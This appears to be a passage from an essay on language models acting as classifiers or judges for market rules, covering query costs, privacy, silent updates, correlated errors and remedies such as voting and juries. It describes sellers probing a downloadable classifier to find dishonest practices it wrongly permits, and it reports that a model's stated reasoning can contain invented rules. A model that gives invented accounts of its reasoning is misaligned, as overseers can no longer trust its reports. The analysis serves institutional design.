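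Language models can therefore probably apply a clear rule at least as consistently as judges. The evidence is much less reassuring for vague rules, where models from different developers have reached different verdicts. The largest tests of this used models from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### Whether cheap queries rescue the oracle

Hadfield and Weingast doubted that a market could rely on a sage who answers every question without explaining how. A language model largely removes their worry about how many questions the sage could answer. If twenty buyers each ask a hundred hypothetical questions to learn how well the classifier serves them, and each answer costs one cent, the total is $20. Computing power still limits what a large service can do. OpenAI has devoted as much as 16 percent of total computing to safety reasoning in some launches, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers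 to select the content that needs closer review.

Privacy depends on where the model runs. The operator of a central service would see every plan that agents asked about. If each buyer instead downloads the same model and the same rules, it can ask in private. In a dispute, everyone can enter the agreed facts and get the same verdict, provided they use identical instructions and settings and turn off the randomness in how models normally choose words. This comes close to the impersonal reasoning that Hadfield and Weingast wanted, because anyone can reproduce a verdict, even without being able to explain how the model reached it.

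A seller can download the model too. Suppose the model wrongly permits 5 percent of dishonest ways to save money, and a seller tests fifty of them. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 92 percent. The seller can then use that method on every customer. Blocklist operators keep their spam traps secret for the same reason. The institution could prevent such tests by keeping the model on its own servers and limiting queries, but then agents would lose their privacy again.

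The model's explanations do not reliably show why it reached a verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's stated reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy it was given. Posner similarly doubts that the reasons AI judges give produced their decisions. Buyers can partly work around this by testing the model on many examples. A supplier that has lost a case has more difficulty, because correcting an error in the stated reasoning may not change the verdict.

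A further difficulty is that the company that runs a model can replace it overnight without changing the published rules. OpenAI argues that published rules restrain change because any change to them has to be explicit, but this applies only to the text of the rules. If an update reverses 5 percent of verdicts and half the buyers' agents still use the old version, the two groups will disagree in those cases, and the reason may not be apparent to either. Hadfield and Weingast's demand for stability therefore has to cover the model as well as the rules.

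### Ten enforcers and one mistake

Agents that share a model also make the same errors at the same time. Suppose ten retailers' agents are each deciding whether to stop buying from a supplier. In one market, each agent uses its own classifier, which misjudges 5 percent of honest suppliers and 5 percent of dishonest ones, and the classifiers' errors are independent. In the other market, all ten agents use a single classifier with the same error rates.

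| Outcome | Ten independent classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| An honest supplier loses no customers | 60% | 95% |
| An honest supplier loses all ten | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| All ten refuse to buy from a cheat | 60% | 95% |
| At least five refuse to buy from a cheat | over 99.99% | 95% |

An honest supplier loses half a customer on average in both markets. With independent classifiers, it will probably lose one customer at most and can survive, whereas a shared classifier creates a one-in-twenty chance that it loses its whole business. The shared classifier's mistake is also likely to recur, because the same model tends to misjudge the same unusual practice every time.

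Which market deters cheats better depends on how many refusals are needed to deter them. If five are enough, the independent classifiers almost never fail. If all ten are necessary, as both buyers are in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the shared classifier works far more often. Independent classifiers also leave at least one agent out of the boycott 40 percent of the time, and the others cannot easily tell whether that agent has made an error or stopped supporting the rules. A unique classification makes a boycott possible, but it also means that all the agents share its errors. In practice, separate models probably fall somewhere between the two columns, since developers train them on much of the same text.

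### Remedies and what they cost

Freezing the model prevents silent updates. An institution could name one downloadable version as its official classifier and announce any replacement months ahead, as browser makers do when they stop trusting a certificate authority. It could also run the new version on old cases first. If 50 of 1,000 past verdicts changed, people could review those cases before the switch. Until then, however, the frozen model would keep making its known mistakes, and sellers would have longer to find ways around it.

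Published precedents would show agents how the rules apply in detail. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe early work on collections of past decisions that could guide AI systems in new cases, as precedents guide courts. They also suggest borrowing lawyers' conventions for interpreting ambiguous texts. Zhang and colleagues point out that disagreements between model judges show where a text needs clearer definitions or more examples, so an institution could look for such disagreements and publish rulings on them. A ruling on the home-school curriculum in the Model Spec would have settled for both judges whether omission counted. But someone has to check each ruling before others rely on it, because a mistaken one spreads its error to every model that reads it. Detailed rulings may also reveal the parties' business secrets.

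Having several models vote reduces errors if the models make different mistakes. Three models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority in only 0.7 percent of cases. If all three are wrong together in 2 percent of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.3 percent of the time. The institution pays for three answers instead of one and must settle the voting rule in advance, which can greatly change the results. In the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, Zhang and colleagues found that all five models' responses failed in 9.7 percent of scenarios when a majority of the judges had to object, and in 49.4 percent when one objection was enough.

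Appeals to humans can correct mistakes that all the models share, but they are slow and expensive. If a jury costs $120 and the losing side appeals one in ten decisions, a service that makes 1,000 decisions a day would pay jurors $12,000 a day. Appeals also mostly help suppliers that the model wrongly condemns, because buyers may never learn that it wrongly cleared a supplier.

The institution could instead send a case to a jury whenever three models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues' agreement rates imply that their three judges were unanimous on only about 58 percent of the responses. Juries would therefore hear about 420 of every 1,000 cases that hard, at a cost of roughly $50,000. They would never see the cases in which all three models had made the same mistake.
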